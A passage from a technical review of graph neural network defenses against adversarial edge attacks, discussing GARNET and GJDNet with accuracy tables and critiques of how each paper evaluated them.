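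| H₂GCN with GARNET | 78.8 → 76.1 | 54.1 → 53.3 | 66.6 → 61.1 | 59.7 → 50.1 |

GARNET's headline gain of 10.2 points is its lead over GNNGuard on Squirrel under Nettack. GPR-GNN did worse there with GNNGuard than with no defense, and the undefended model was only 4.2 points behind GARNET. GARNET's result with H₂GCN is more impressive, since H₂GCN lost 26 points to Nettack on Squirrel without GARNET and less than 1 with it. These results again use the original graphs, which contain duplicate articles. Two duplicates have identical coordinates, so GARNET links them too.

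On ogbn-arxiv, after a scalable gradient-based attack with a budget of 50% of the edges, GARNET kept 60.9% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GNNGuard and 39.1% for a GCN. An MLP, which ignores edges, scored 52.5% on that graph in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so GARNET probably gets useful information from the edges even under a very heavy attack.

GARNET is the only one of the three defenses in this section that was tested against anything close to an adaptive attack. Its nearest-neighbor step has no usable gradient, so Deng and colleagues used LowBlow, an existing attack that changes the strongest components. On Cora with a 20% budget, the accuracy of GCN-SVD's low-rank step combined with GPR-GNN fell to 26.0%, far below the 74.8% of GPR-GNN alone. GARNET's accuracy was 77.7%, about 4 points lower than under Metattack. The result is encouraging, but LowBlow targets low-rank defenses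 in general, and the researchers ran it on one homophilous graph. An attacker could replace the nearest-neighbor step with a smooth approximation and compute gradients through that, or guide the search by hand as Mujkanovic and colleagues did against SVD-GCN.

### GJDNet: removing neighbors that are unusual in either direction

If attacks add similar neighbors on some graphs and dissimilar ones on others, a filter should look for neighbors that differ from the rest of the neighborhood. Cui and colleagues built GJDNet on this idea. It projects each node's features into three smaller spaces with learned weights and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of connected nodes in each space. For each node, it then finds a typical similarity among the neighbors, using the median if a few very low scores pull the mean down, and the mean otherwise. The filter masks every neighbor whose score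 is at least ε above or below the typical one.

In the marketplace example, the seller's five genuine edges had similarities of 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the attack edge had 0.4. The mean of all six is about 0.12, so any ε between about 0.12 and 0.28 removes the attack edge and keeps the others. GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard did the reverse. The filter works only if a node's genuine neighbors are about equally similar to it and attack edges are a minority.

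However, the filter hardly acted under the settings that worked best. On Cora, the best ε was 0.8, which would remove nothing in this example. GJDNet also skips the filter for nodes with too few neighbors, and the best minimum was 7 neighbors on Cora and 6 on Cornell. The average node has about four neighbors in Cora and three in Cornell, so most nodes go unfiltered. It's therefore odd that removing the filter lowered accuracy on Cornell from 53.8% to 40.8% in the ablation.

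After the filter come several rounds of attention, in which each node's vector in each space moves toward those of its unmasked neighbors. A last step then splits every edge's weight of 1 among the three spaces according to similarity:

$$Z^{(k)} = (R^{(k)} \odot A)\,H^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k R^{(k)}_{ij} = 1$$

R⁽ᵏ⁾ holds each edge's share in space k, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This step uses all edges, including the masked ones. The paper's stability analysis proves that an attack edge can't gain weight this way, but the edge doesn't lose its total weight either.

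GJDNet also uses a different classifier. It represents each class by the average vector of its labeled nodes and draws a sphere around that center, reaching the farthest labeled node in the class. Training makes the spheres compact and pushes them apart. GJDNet assigns a node to the class whose center is nearest among the spheres that contain the node, and rejects nodes that fall outside every sphere. Under MinMax with a 5% budget, it rejected 46% to 78% of the perturbed test nodes, depending on the graph. The paper doesn't report the share of clean nodes rejected or explain how rejected nodes count toward accuracy, and both matter for judging the results.

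The table gives accuracy in percent without an attack and after MinMax changed 25% of the edges. SimPGCN is an older defense that adds a graph linking nodes with similar features.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | SimPGCN | GJDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.7 → 74.2 | 82.9 → 75.2 | 85.6 → 77.7 |
| Pubmed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 86.1 → 62.7 | 87.5 → 77.1 | 88.2 → 68.0 |
| Photo | 86.7 → 64.5 | 89.4 → 70.3 | 87.2 → 69.3 | 96.4 → 74.9 |
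| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 43.5 → 34.9 | 46.9 → 42.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 55.0 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 53.8 | 66.7 → 60.5 |
| Wisconsin | 40.5 → 36.5 | 47.5 → 41.1 | 60.9 → 56.2 | 61.4 → 57.2 |
| Actor | 26.1 → 25.0 | 28.2 → 26.0 | 27.9 → 26.1 | 33.4 → 28.6 |

GJDNet has the highest accuracy on the four heterophilous graphs but is clearly less accurate than SimPGCN on Pubmed. Under attack on Cornell, it led the next-best model, which isn't in the table, by 0.8 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the graph's 183 nodes.

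GCN-Jaccard beat the plain GCN on all four heterophilous graphs, by 8 to 9 points on Cornell and Texas without any attack. Deleting genuine edges evidently did no harm, because a GCN does worse with the edges of these graphs than without them. In the EvenNet experiments, an MLP beat a GCN by 16 points on Cornell, 9 on Texas and 7 on Actor. GJDNet also leads the GCN by 7 points on clean Actor. Cui and colleagues have no features-only baseline, so GJDNet may do little more than an MLP on Actor. On Texas, where it leads the GCN by 20 points, it is more likely to be using the edges.

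GJDNet was tested only against MinMax, Nettack and random changes, none of them designed to attack it, and it was not compared with GARNET, EvenNet or NSPGNN. With a tolerance of 0.8, an adaptive attacker would only need to connect the target to nodes whose similarity to it is roughly typical. On a graph where most edges join nodes of different classes, many nodes of the wrong class would qualify.
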